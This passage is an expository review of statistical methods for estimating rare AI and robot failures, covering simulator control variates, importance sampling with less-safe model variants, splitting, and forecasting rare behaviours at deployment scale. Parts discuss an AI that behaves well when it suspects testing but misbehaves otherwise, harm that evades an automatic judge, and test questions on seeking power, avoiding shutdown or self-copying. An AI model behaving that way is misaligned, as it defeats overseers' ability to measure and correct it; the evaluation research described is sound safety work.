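| Single-task controller, many objects | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| General controller, four starting positions | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| General controller, three starting positions | 0.98 | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

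The last two tests differ only in that the researchers dropped one starting position. That position was hard both in reality and in simulation, so the simulator could predict some of the failures there. Without it, the arm nearly always succeeded, and the simulator could not predict the few exceptions. The correlation therefore depends on the mix of scenarios as well as on the simulator, so a developer can't assume that a correlation measured on one set of tests will hold for another.

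In the last test, correcting the estimate with the simulator would have made it worse, because the difference between the two scores varied twice as much as the real score did. Fitting β to the data would have given a value near zero and avoided this problem, but fitting is itself risky when there are few pairs.

A 90% confidence interval should contain the true average in 90% of repeated experiments. If it does so less often, this is called miscoverage. Badithela and colleagues warn that control variates can cause miscoverage in small samples, because the developer uses the same few pairs to choose β and to estimate the remaining variance. In some samples the simulator looks better than it is, and the interval comes out too narrow. The researchers checked this on artificial data with a known average, using 100 pairs. When the correlation was very high, the control-variate intervals missed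 the true average too often, and adding simulations made the problem worse. This happened in the same cases where those intervals were narrower than the ones from the researchers' own method. With real data, a developer doesn't know the true average, so she can't tell whether her intervals miss it too often.

Their own method uses intervals that are valid for any number of pairs, as long as the scores have a known minimum and maximum. The paired and extra scenarios must still come from the same population, which was only approximately true in their experiment. For the general controller, they took about 2,100 extra objects from a virtual library. With four starting positions, the simulated score averaged 0.820 on the paired objects but 0.772 on the library objects, which lowers the estimate of the real average from 0.825 to about 0.78. If the library objects are simply harder than the kitchen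 items, this correction introduces an error that the interval doesn't account for. Badithela and colleagues acknowledge that no large collection of real objects with matching virtual copies exists yet.

*Sim2Val* relies on the same assumption. It notes as a limitation that developers often collect data mainly from interesting or dangerous scenarios, which are not a random sample of use.

### Correlations that do not help

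Robotics papers often report correlations much higher than these. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), an overview of AI agents for physical tasks, mentions a simulator whose scores correlated at 0.989 with real results across eight controllers. But that correlation is between averages, with one real and one simulated score per controller, while the ρ in the variance formula is the correlation across individual tests of a single controller.

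A simulation can match real success rates without predicting which individual attempts will fail. Suppose one controller succeeds in 90% of attempts and another in 50%, both in reality and in simulation. If chance alone decides which attempts fail, each controller's simulated and real results are uncorrelated, so extra simulations do not reduce the variance of either controller's estimated success rate.

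A correlation across averages can also be high when the simulated success rates are badly wrong. In *SimFoundry* (2026), the correlation for a dish-stacking task is 0.883, calculated from only three controllers, although one of them succeeded in 100% of real trials and 34% of simulated ones. *X2Real* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.74 between real and simulated success rates, but on one task a controller succeeded 70% of the time in reality and never in simulation.

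Simulations also often overestimate real performance. All the controllers in *SO-101 Bench* (2026) did better in simulation than in reality, by 9 to 31 percentage points. Paired simulated and real attempts had the same outcome 56% to 91% of the time, depending on the controller, and in 57 of the 67 disagreements the robot succeeded in simulation and failed in reality. *CoRMA* (2026) describes a method that succeeded almost every time in simulated assembly tasks but only 25% and 12.5% of the time on a real robot. *SO-101 Bench* recommends treating simulated success as an upper limit on real success. That may be sensible for its own simulator, but it would have been wrong for the dish-stacking task.

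Such correlations help developers choose between controllers, but a developer who needs to know how often one controller fails should look for paired tests of that controller. *When the World Is the Test Suite* recommends that every report state whether paired real trials exist and how many there are.

Randomness is a further problem for language models, because they sample each answer afresh. Imagine a simulator that perfectly reproduces reality, where half the scenarios have a 20% chance of failure and the other half have none. If a tester runs each scenario once in simulation and once in reality, the correlation between the results is only 0.11, and simulation can remove about 1% of the variance. If she runs each scenario many times in simulation and uses the average, it can remove 11%. For each real starting position of their robot, Badithela and colleagues similarly averaged 20 simulated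 attempts from points within a two-centimetre square.

### Why rare failures are harder

Suppose a real failure occurs in a small share *p* of scenarios. The simulator catches half of these failures and raises an equal number of false alarms. Simulated failures are then as common as real ones, and the two coincide in a share *p*/2 of scenarios. The correlation is

ρ = (*p*/2 − *p*²)/(*p*(1 − *p*))

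which is about 0.5 for small *p*. Unlimited simulation would therefore reduce the variance by at most a quarter, and 100,000 paired tests would be worth about 133,000 real tests without a simulator.

For rare failures, ρ² is roughly the share of real failures that the simulator catches multiplied by the share of its alarms that are real. Both shares have to be about 95% to remove 90% of the variance, and false alarms make that very difficult. Suppose a failure happens once in 10,000 scenarios, and a simulator catches every one but also raises a false alarm in 1% of safe scenarios. Its predictions are correct in about 99% of scenarios, but only about one alarm in a hundred is real, so it can remove only about 1% of the variance.

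The pairs may also contain no failures. With a failure rate of one in 1,000, there is a 74% chance that 300 paired tests will all succeed in reality. If a developer then calculates β from the pairs, β, the estimated failure rate and the estimated variance will all be zero, which is too confident. The rule of three still gives an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate.

*MANIGUARD* (2026), a study of robot safety, provides some direct evidence that unsafe behaviour is harder to predict. It compares three controllers in four matched settings, with 30 attempts per controller in each setting in simulation and another 30 on a real arm. The correlation between simulated and real rates was 0.91 for task success but only 0.09 for safety violations. However, the same kinds of unsafe behaviour appeared in both. For example, one controller knocked over an object before opening a drawer, both in simulation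 and on the real arm. The simulator could therefore help engineers identify what might go wrong, but not estimate how often it would happen.

One partial solution is to measure something more common than the failure itself. In 500 paired tasks, the software company would expect only one attempted wrongful deletion, but it might see the agent open the wrong database 40 times. Its sandbox could help estimate that rate, perhaps with software that imitates the real tools' replies. The company would still need evidence of how often opening the wrong database leads to a deletion. The driving result has a similar limitation, because a car's average distance from other vehicles can stay the same while very close passes become more frequent. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method estimates averages and may miss such extremes. Importance sampling, which deliberately draws dangerous scenarios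 and then reweights the results, is better suited to measuring extremes.

### Sending only doubtful scenarios to the costly simulator

A developer who wants to find and fix failures doesn't need an unbiased average, so she can use a fast simulator to choose which tests to run in a slower, more realistic one. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) does this for driving software. Its fast simulators give the software the exact position of every obstacle and use simple formulas for the car's motion. The slow ones use more detailed physics, and some also simulate the sensors. In these experiments, a fast run took about a quarter to just over half as long as a slow one.

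The researchers first ran 592 scenarios in both simulators and recorded whether the verdicts agreed. They trained a classifier to predict agreement from a scenario's settings, such as the car's speed and a pedestrian's distance. A search program then generated new scenarios by repeatedly combining and altering the most dangerous ones so far. Each new scenario ran in the fast simulator if the classifier estimated the chance of agreement at above 80%, and in the slow one otherwise.

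When a failure occurs only in the fast simulator, the search wastes time on a false alarm. It is more serious when a failure would occur only in the slow simulator, because a scenario run in the fast one is then counted as safe and the search misses the failure.

The researchers tested two driving systems, Autoware Mini and FrenetiX, in three kinds of scenario. They gave each method the same search time and ran it six times per scenario. SimFusion found an average of 156 confirmed failures per run, 2.1 times as many as the 74 found by searching with the slow simulator alone. The fast simulator alone found about eight. SimFusion also used 31% fewer slow simulations, 3,085 compared with 4,500. Counting the 592 slow simulations that produced the classifier's training data reduces that saving to about 18%, although it could be larger for a developer who used the same classifier in more searches.

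"Confirmed" here means that a failure also occurred in the slow simulator. Nobody tested these scenarios on a road, so a failure caused by a flaw in the slow simulator would still count as confirmed. Both simulators may also miss some real failures.

The researchers also replaced the classifier with a random choice between the two simulators. SimFusion found 17% more failures than this random version for Autoware Mini and 22% more for FrenetiX. Going by those figures, random choice found roughly 1.8 and 2.2 times as many failures as the slow simulator alone. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from mixing the simulators, although Sorokin and colleagues attribute it to the classifier. Speed explains at most part of the improvement, because when another car cut into the lane, SimFusion found 38% more failures than the slow-only search despite testing slightly fewer scenarios.

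The classifier's accuracy may explain why it added so little. The two simulators agreed on 78.5% of the Autoware Mini scenarios. When the classifiers for that system predicted agreement, they seem to have been right 79% to 80% of the time, hardly better than always assuming agreement. For FrenetiX, the simulators agreed on 62.3% of scenarios and the classifier was right about 74% of the time, so it had learned more.

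These rates of agreement overstate how well the simulators match. Most scenarios passed in both simulators, and only 1.7% failed in both. The paper's detailed figures imply that the correlation between the verdicts was about 0.05 for one driving system and −0.14 for the other. Two unrelated simulators with the same failure rates would have agreed about as often. The fast simulator's verdicts would therefore be useless as a control variate. The paper's text describes missed failures as more common than false alarms, but the figures in one of its footnotes imply the opposite, so it is unclear which were more common.

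Missed failures were not rare. The researchers took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the fast simulator and ran them in the slow one. In the emergency braking scenario, 20% failed, and in FrenetiX's lane-change scenario, 16% did. Developers who use this method shouldn't treat a pass in the fast simulator as evidence that a scenario is safe.

She can still estimate how many failures she has missed. Suppose the software company routes tasks between its sandbox and its copied systems in this way, and 1,000 tasks pass in the sandbox. It runs a random 100 of them on the copied systems, and two fail. It would estimate that about 20 of the 1,000 would fail on the copied systems, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 70. This is not a failure rate for real use, because the search generates difficult tasks on purpose.

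## Estimating the probability of failures too rare to sample

A spot check like the software company's works because some of the tasks fail. If the failure rate is one in a million, any affordable sample will probably contain no failures, and the company learns only an upper bound. Statisticians describe the precision of such a sample by its relative error, which is the standard deviation of the estimate divided by the true value. For a failure with a small probability *p* and *n* independent samples,

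relative error ≈ 1/√(*np*)

Here *np* is the expected number of failures, so a relative error of 10% takes about 100 failures. At *p* = 10⁻⁶, that means 100 million samples, compared with the three million samples without a failure needed for an upper bound at that level under the rule of three. If each answer is 500 tokens long, the model has to write 50 billion tokens in reply to a single question.

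Physicists and financial analysts have long estimated the probability of rare events with methods that need less computation than direct sampling. Researchers began applying these methods to language models only recently, and Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, describe this work as still at an early stage.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

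A query's elicitation probability is the chance that a model's sampled answer to it shows a given behaviour. Most safety tests can't measure this probability because they sample only one or a few answers per query.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much such tests can miss. They gave 313 harmful queries to five open models that had received safety training, without trying to bypass that training. First they took each model's greedy answer, produced by always picking the most likely next token. Then they sampled 10,000 answers to each query, and another AI model, the judge, scored every answer for harmfulness.

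| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy answer | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column is sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of perfectly safe queries would end up with at least one flag. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge errs less often, because even if every flag on that model's answers were a mistake, the error rate would be only about 2 in 100,000. If the judge errs equally rarely on Llama-3.1-8B, mistakes explain at most 18 of that model's 74 percentage points.

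### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

Sampling 10,000 answers to every query is expensive, and it still says little about probabilities below 10⁻⁴. Angell and colleagues therefore use importance sampling, which links two versions of the same model. They alter the target's internal activity to make a less safe variant, sample answers from the variant, and correct for the difference:

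estimated rate = (1/*n*) × Σ *h*(*x*ᵢ) × *p*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ)

Here *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the variant's answers, and *h* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. The target would give answer *x* with probability *p*(*x*), and the variant gives it with probability *q*(*x*). The answer's weight is *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*). Testers can calculate both probabilities by running the finished answer through each model and multiplying the token probabilities. Robotics teams, however, can't calculate the probability of a particular real trial.

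Suppose the target gives a harmful answer once in a million times and the variant once in a hundred, and every harmful answer is 10,000 times as likely under the variant. Each harmful answer then has a weight of 10⁻⁴. In 1,000 samples from the variant, the tester should see about ten harmful answers, which gives an estimate of 10 × 10⁻⁴/1,000 = 10⁻⁶. The relative error is about 31%, and plain sampling would need about ten million answers from the target to achieve the same.

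The variant must have some chance of giving every harmful answer that the target could give, a condition called shared support. Otherwise, the estimate leaves out the probability of the answers that the variant can never give.

### When the variant rarely fails in the right way

Even when the variant can produce every failure, it may produce some too rarely to sample. Suppose the company's agent can destroy live data in two ways. In each task, it has a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁷ of issuing a delete command and 6 × 10⁻⁷ of overwriting the data with an old backup. The company makes a variant that deletes the data in one task in ten but overwrites it in only one in ten million.

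In 1,000 tasks, the variant deletes data about 100 times, and each deletion has a weight of 4 × 10⁻⁶. The estimate is therefore about 4 × 10⁻⁷, with an apparent error of about 10%, although the true rate is 10⁻⁶. If the company repeated this 10,000 times, it would see about one overwrite, whose weight of 6 would raise the estimate from that repetition to 0.006. The estimator is unbiased because the rare, huge overestimate offsets all the underestimates, but the company will almost certainly get an underestimate.

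Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance into two parts:

variance = (μ²/*n*) × [(1 − *r*)/*r* + χ²/*r*]

The true probability is μ, and *r* is the share of the variant's samples that are failures. χ² measures how much the variant's mix of failures differs from the target's, and is zero if they match. In the example, *r* is 0.1, so the first term is 9, but χ² is about 360,000, so the second term is about 3.6 million. For plain sampling, the whole bracket would be about one million. The variant's estimate therefore has about 3.6 times the variance of plain sampling, even though the variant fails 100,000 times as often as the target.

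A tester can't reliably detect this problem from her samples. Yang and colleagues point out that the variant seldom produces the failures with the largest weights, so a batch of samples can look stable because it contains none of them.

Long outputs make the problem worse, because an answer's weight is a product over all its tokens. Suppose the two models' probabilities differ by about 10% at each token, in a random direction. The variation in weights then multiplies the number of samples needed by about seven over 200 tokens, and by hundreds of millions over 2,000. An agent can easily write 2,000 tokens in one task, so its variant would have to stay extremely close to the target or differ from it at only a few points.

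As precautions, Angell and colleagues blend the variant's token probabilities with the target's, which guarantees shared support, and they can let the target write the rest of an answer after its opening, so that later tokens don't change the weight. They then use a tenth of the queries to choose the settings that should give the least variable estimates.

### How well the estimates match

With these precautions, the method matched brute-force sampling's estimates while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 answers, although brute-force sampling would usually find no harmful answer in that many. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts in reply to ordinary questions, and it helped most where those faults were rarest.

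But the brute-force figures can't confirm the smallest estimates. At a probability of 10⁻⁴, 10,000 samples contain one harmful answer on average, so the reference value has a relative error of about 100%. The researchers also left out queries for which brute force found no harmful answers. Some of their estimates are far below 10⁻⁴, including 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4, and nobody has checked those against direct sampling.

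Small changes in wording also had large effects. The researchers had another model reword 309 of the queries 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For one query about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ with the original wording and 0.19 with the worst rewording. An accurate estimate for one query is therefore little help in predicting the risk from the next one a user types, and extrapolating across queries requires a separate method.

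Yang and colleagues tested importance sampling on much rarer events. They trained the variant with a signal that favoured steps towards the failure and a penalty for moving too far from the target, so they needed no examples of the failure. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, they suggest a signal that favours any delete command. The variant would then also try to delete data without the permissions, but this would only waste samples. A signal that left out one route to the failure would be worse, because the variant would rarely take that route.

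They tested this method on more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as low as 10⁻⁹. For the simplest kind of event, the presence of particular tokens in the output, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling at probabilities below 10⁻⁷, even counting training. On GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, estimates from 128 samples fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability in 95% of repeated runs, averaged over events below 10⁻⁷. That would be poor precision for a common failure, but it is useful when the alternative is to observe no failures at all. However, the larger of the two models tested has only 2.6 billion parameters, and a token appearing in the output is a much simpler event than an agent deciding to delete a database.

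### Estimating a probability without finding a failure

Importance sampling can give a positive estimate only if at least one sample is a failure. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues for methods without this requirement. It focuses mainly on an AI system that behaves well whenever it suspects a test. Such a system may still mistake a test for real use and misbehave once in a trillion times, which is too rare for any search to find. A harmless system would almost never cause a complicated catastrophe by accident, so even a rough estimate of the probability of catastrophe might distinguish the two.

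The proposal is to follow the network's calculation one layer at a time. Researchers start with a description of the possible inputs, such as a bell curve for each number and the correlations between them. They work out approximately how each layer changes that description, then use the final version to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. For example, if a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is independently active 1% of the time, the estimate is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰.

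That figure holds only if the features are independent. If one internal decision to cause harm activates all 20, the true probability could be as high as 1%. The method needs to detect this kind of deliberate decision, so the researchers would first have to find that common cause in the network. They would also need a reliable way to recognise catastrophic outputs, which the Alignment Research Center says it doesn't know how to build.

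Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared the two approaches on language models with one, two and four layers. Each model always picked its top-scoring token, and the task was to estimate how often it would pick a particular token on random inputs, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true rates, chose 256 tokens with rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ for each model and kind of input, and then allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model.

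Two of the methods use forms of importance sampling that search for inputs likely to produce the token. The first treats each position in the input separately, while the second changes one token at a time and can find tokens that matter in combination. The other two methods use the model's activations, the numbers it calculates just before it scores the possible tokens. One, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each recorded set of activations into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The other fits a bell curve to the gap between the token's score and the top score.

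The two importance sampling methods did best. Recombination came next, and the bell curve method was barely better than giving every token the same estimate. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that its approach had not beaten importance sampling.

Wu and Hilton still see a reason to pursue the alternative. If a model calculates SHA-256, a standard scrambling function, on its input, nobody can find an input that gives one chosen output, so importance sampling fails. But anyone can estimate that output's probability by treating the outputs as random. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that later work can beat sampling for wide networks with random weights. However, those networks have learned nothing, so they can't contain the kind of hidden decision that worries the Alignment Research Center.

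### Reaching a rare failure in steps

Multilevel splitting replaces one tiny probability with several larger ones. Suppose the company has a score for how close an unfinished task is to a wrongful deletion. It starts 1,000 runs and finds the score that only the top 100 reach. It drops the other 900, copies the survivors until there are 1,000 runs again, and lets each copy continue with fresh random choices. Then it sets a higher threshold in the same way. If the sixth threshold is the deletion itself and a tenth of the runs pass each one, the estimate is

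0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶

Each factor is estimated from about 100 survivors, so its relative variance is 0.9/100, or 0.009. The six variances add up to 0.054, which gives a relative error of about 23%. The company needs about 6,000 partial runs to reach this accuracy, while plain sampling would need about 18.5 million full runs. The calculation assumes that the copies soon behave independently. In practice, copies of the same run share its history, so the error is larger. The company would also have to copy the sandbox along with each run, including every file the agent had changed.

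The score is the weak point of this method. If some runs look safe right up until they make a deletion, the company will usually drop them before the deletion happens.

Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to activations, using the same small models and tokens as Wu and Hilton. Activations are easier to change gradually than text because they are numbers. The algorithm measures the gap between the chosen token's score and the highest score of any other token. It raises the threshold for this gap until the chosen token has the highest score, while a distribution fitted to ordinary activations keeps the changes plausible.

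Importance sampling often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens because it found no input that produced them. Recombination never did this, but its estimates were too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu attribute the overestimates to its assumption that the two parts are independent. Splitting came closer to the true values on average, but its errors varied more from token to token.

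Splitting also has its own bias, because the fitted distribution is only an approximation. For inputs made of random hexadecimal characters, it sometimes gave estimates that were far too low, and the researchers traced this to a poor fit at the extremes. The algorithm may also reach activations that no real text could produce, and more runs would not correct either error.

### Splitting partly written answers

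In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare failures without fitting a distribution. The target model writes many answers at once. At intervals, the algorithm groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in the failure. It divides the next round of writing equally between the groups and adjusts each answer's weight to compensate.

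For example, suppose 990 of 1,000 unfinished answers look harmless and ten look promising. The algorithm keeps 500 of the harmless ones and copies the promising ones until there are also 500. Each promising answer then has a weight of 0.01/500, or 0.00002. If 50 of them end in the failure and no others do, the estimate is 0.001. Plain sampling would have found about one failure in 1,000 answers, giving a much less precise estimate.

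The estimate is unbiased however the algorithm forms the groups, but its precision depends heavily on the grouping. Liu and colleagues tested this on a small story-writing model and a failure with a probability of about 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, using 14,336 samples per run. They compared their method with importance sampling in the style of Angell and colleagues and with twisted SMC, which trains an extra network to steer unfinished answers towards the failure.

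| Method | Average estimate | Runs that gave zero | Efficiency relative to plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted ensemble, model's internal activity and then a toxicity score | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9% | 2.16 |
| Weighted ensemble, toxicity score only | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| Weighted ensemble, random groups | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 91.2% | 0.18 |
| Importance sampling | 1.67 × 10⁻⁵ | 10.9% | about 0.6 |
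| Twisted SMC | 1.37 × 10⁻⁵ | 12.5% | about 0.5 |

The last two efficiencies follow from the reported spread of the estimates. Plain sampling would have given zero in about 84% of runs, a failure that most of these methods avoided. But only the first was more efficient than plain sampling, by a factor of about two. The other four had a larger variance. With random groups, nearly every run gave zero. The remaining three methods rarely gave zero, so their large variance presumably came from a few runs with estimates that were much too high.

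The evidence from larger models is weaker. On three harmful queries to Llama-3.1-8B, weighted ensemble sampling came closer to the reference values than the other methods. But the failure rates were between 0.25% and 3.8%, and each method had 1,024 samples. For the two more common failures, plain sampling with as many samples would have been about as precise or better.

Weighted ensembles have a clearer advantage when the definition of a failure changes after sampling. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold for another story prompt, which raised the true rate from 4.39 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.89 × 10⁻⁴, and reused the old samples. Importance sampling had been within about 3% of the original rate but was now 58% too low, because its variant seldom produced the milder toxicity that now counted. The best weighted ensemble estimates stayed within about 2%. Reusing samples this way would help the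 company if it counted only delete commands at first and later realised that overwriting data is just as harmful.

### Errors of the automatic judge

All of these methods estimate how often the judge reports a failure, so none of them can correct the judge's mistakes. False alarms distort the estimate more than missed failures do. Suppose the true rate is 10⁻⁶ and the judge flags one harmless answer in 10,000. Even a perfect estimator will then give about 10⁻⁴, a hundred times too high. If the judge instead misses half of the real failures, the estimate is half the true value.

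Missed failures are more worrying if they have something in common. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could cause harm in ways the judge doesn't detect. The estimate could then be close to zero for the behaviour that matters most.

People can check for false alarms fairly easily by reading the flagged answers with large weights, since an importance sampling estimate often depends on only a few of them. The company can avoid much of the problem by using the database's log to determine whether the agent deleted anything, but it has no such record for failures like misleading advice.

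### When an overestimate is the better mistake

The best estimator also depends on what a wrong estimate would cost. Wu and Hilton score each estimate with

loss = *P*/*E* − ln(*P*/*E*) − 1

where *P* is the true probability and *E* the estimate. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.40, while one ten times too low has a loss of 6.70. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so they first adjusted each method's results with a curve fitted to the known probabilities. A developer can't do that, because those probabilities are what she wants to find.

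Parulekar and Liu replace this with a family of losses that stay finite at zero and have an adjustable penalty for underestimates. When tenfold errors in either direction were penalized about equally, splitting did better than recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, recombination did better because most of its errors were overestimates.

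A developer deciding whether to release an agent that could cause irreversible damage may therefore prefer recombination. It would be a poor choice for a team deciding which of 500 minor faults to investigate first, because its overestimates grow as events become rarer, so it would rank the rarest faults too high.

The developer could instead use the least biased estimator and add an explicit safety margin, so that others could see how cautious she had been. But the margin would have to cover the estimator's errors, which varied between tokens by 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude for the methods that Parulekar and Liu tested. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a 95% margin means multiplying the estimate by about 10 at the low end of that range and by more than 100,000 at the high end. At the high end, an estimate of 10⁻⁹ would give an upper bound of about 10⁻⁴, which she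 could have established with roughly 24,000 tests without a failure.

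## Forecasting the worst case at deployment scale from a small test

A developer who can estimate the elicitation probability of any single query still doesn't know which queries users will send. She might test a thousand queries before release, while users send millions afterwards, and the riskiest of those will probably be riskier than anything in her test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, proposes a way to forecast how much riskier those queries will be.

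The method measures how close each harmless-looking test result came to a failure. If a model refuses all of 1,000 harmful requests, a simple count shows no failures, but some requests may have had a one in a thousand chance of succeeding and others one in a billion. The developer can use the highest of these probabilities to estimate how quickly risk rises as queries become rarer, then extend the trend to queries rarer than those in the test. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a short summary for general readers, compares this to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to predict the temperature further down.

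### Three risks to forecast

Let *p* be a query's elicitation probability, and let *Q*(*n*) be the value of *p* that one query in *n* reaches or exceeds. *Q*(100) is then the threshold for the riskiest 1% of queries. Jones and colleagues use *Q*(*n*) to forecast three things:

- The worst-query risk is the highest *p* among *n* queries in deployment. The forecast is simply *Q*(*n*).
- The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose *p* is above some threshold, such as 0.5. If *Q*(*n*) reaches 0.5 at *n* = 1,000,000, the share is one in a million.
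- The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of *n* queries once, or 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). The researchers estimate it by simulation, using measured probabilities for ordinary queries and forecast ones for the rarest.

### Why the highest scores might lie on a line

A probability can't rise above 1, so a straight line through the probabilities themselves would eventually give impossible values. Jones and colleagues therefore convert each *p* to a score,

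ψ = −log(−log *p*)

where the logarithms are natural. The score has no upper limit. It is −2.22 for *p* = 0.0001, 0.37 for *p* = 0.5 and 4.6 for *p* = 0.99.

The reason to expect a line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the highest of many random draws. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of that highest value approaches one of three families, whatever distribution the draws came from. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores lead to the Gumbel family, in which the chance that the highest value exceeds *x* is

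1 − exp(−e^(−(*x* − μ)/β))

Here μ sets the location of the distribution and β sets its spread. When *x* is large, this is close to e^(−(*x* − μ)/β), whose logarithm is a straight line in *x*. The tail of the individual scores has the same form. If *S*(ψ) is the share of queries with a score above ψ, then for high scores

log *S*(ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*

with a negative slope *a*. One query in *n* exceeds the score at which *S* = 1/*n*. Substituting this gives −log *n* = *a*ψ + *b*, so

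ψ = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*

In the paper, this last formula has log *n* − *b*, which doesn't follow from the line above it and looks like a misprint. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) has log *n* + *b*.

The researchers estimate *a* and *b* by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test. In a test of 1,000 queries, these scores run from roughly the riskiest 1% to the riskiest 0.1%.

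They chose the Gumbel family by analogy with scaling laws, in which the logarithm of a model's average error falls in roughly a straight line against the logarithm of the training computation. Picking the riskiest of *n* queries is also a kind of optimisation, so it might follow a similar rule. The analogy is a reason to try a straight line here, but the evidence that it fits has to come from tests.

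### A worked example

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest 1% have a *p* of at least 0.0001 and the riskiest 0.1% have a *p* of at least 0.001. From the first threshold to the second, −log *p* falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. A straight line in ψ means −log *p* falls by another quarter each time queries become ten times rarer.

| Share of queries | ψ | −log *p* | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
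| Top 1% (measured) | −2.22 | 9.21 | 0.0001 |
| Top 0.1% (measured) | −1.93 | 6.91 | 0.001 |
| Top 0.01% (forecast) | −1.64 | 5.18 | 0.006 |
| Top 0.001% (forecast) | −1.36 | 3.89 | 0.02 |

The forecast worst-query risk for 100,000 queries is therefore about 0.02. Assuming that *p* would keep rising tenfold would have given 0.1. With the misprinted sign, the formula would give 0.99.

The three risks can differ greatly in the same deployment. On this line, only about one query in 100 billion would produce the failure more than half the time. But over 100,000 queries, the riskiest 1% alone would create about a 42% chance of at least one failure, and over a million queries the chance would be above 99%. Jones and colleagues likewise found that aggregate risk can be high even when no single query is very dangerous.

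### How accurate the forecasts were

Their main experiments used requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A version of Claude without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries about each one. The researchers tested two Claude models and their two base models. They split the queries into small test sets of 100 to 1,000 and separate "deployment" sets of 10,000 to 90,000, so they could check each forecast against measured values.

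Most of these experiments measured the probability that the model would output one fixed sentence containing a key piece of information, or one important word in that sentence, because this can be calculated in a single run of the model. They did not measure whether an answer was useful to an attacker, and the same information in different words didn't count.

They compared the method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores in the test set and so depends mostly on ordinary queries. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was off by a factor of ten.

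| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. However, their average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three powers of ten on average. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline.

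The paper's introduction and Anthropic's summary give a higher success rate, with 86% of forecasts within a factor of ten. That figure covers only forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 in the tests about dangerous information, so it doesn't measure the method's accuracy in general or for smaller tests. Each substance had only 100,000 queries, so the researchers could make this split just once for each substance and model.

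A smaller experiment used a more realistic measure of harm. The researchers sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries and counted how many contained the key information. The forecasts' average error was 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of about 1.5, compared with 0.47 powers of ten when using the highest *p* in the test set as the forecast. But the forecasts stopped at 10,000 queries and covered only substances for which the highest *p* among 100 queries was below 0.5, since those are the cases in which a developer would want a forecast.

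The last set of experiments used multiple-choice questions in which Claude could choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The researchers varied the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) 100,000 times instead of varying the user query. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. Its advantage was smaller when no system prompt in the test had made the bad choice the likelier one, with errors of 0.14 and 0.18. This is the case in which a developer most needs a forecast. The two methods had similar errors when forecasting a combined measure of the answers to ten questions, such as the average probability of a bad choice.

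### What the line assumes

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same source, and leave changes in the mix of queries to later work. Even if the assumption holds, the ten highest scores may not predict the rest of the tail well. Schwarzer and Niekum separate the resulting error into three parts.

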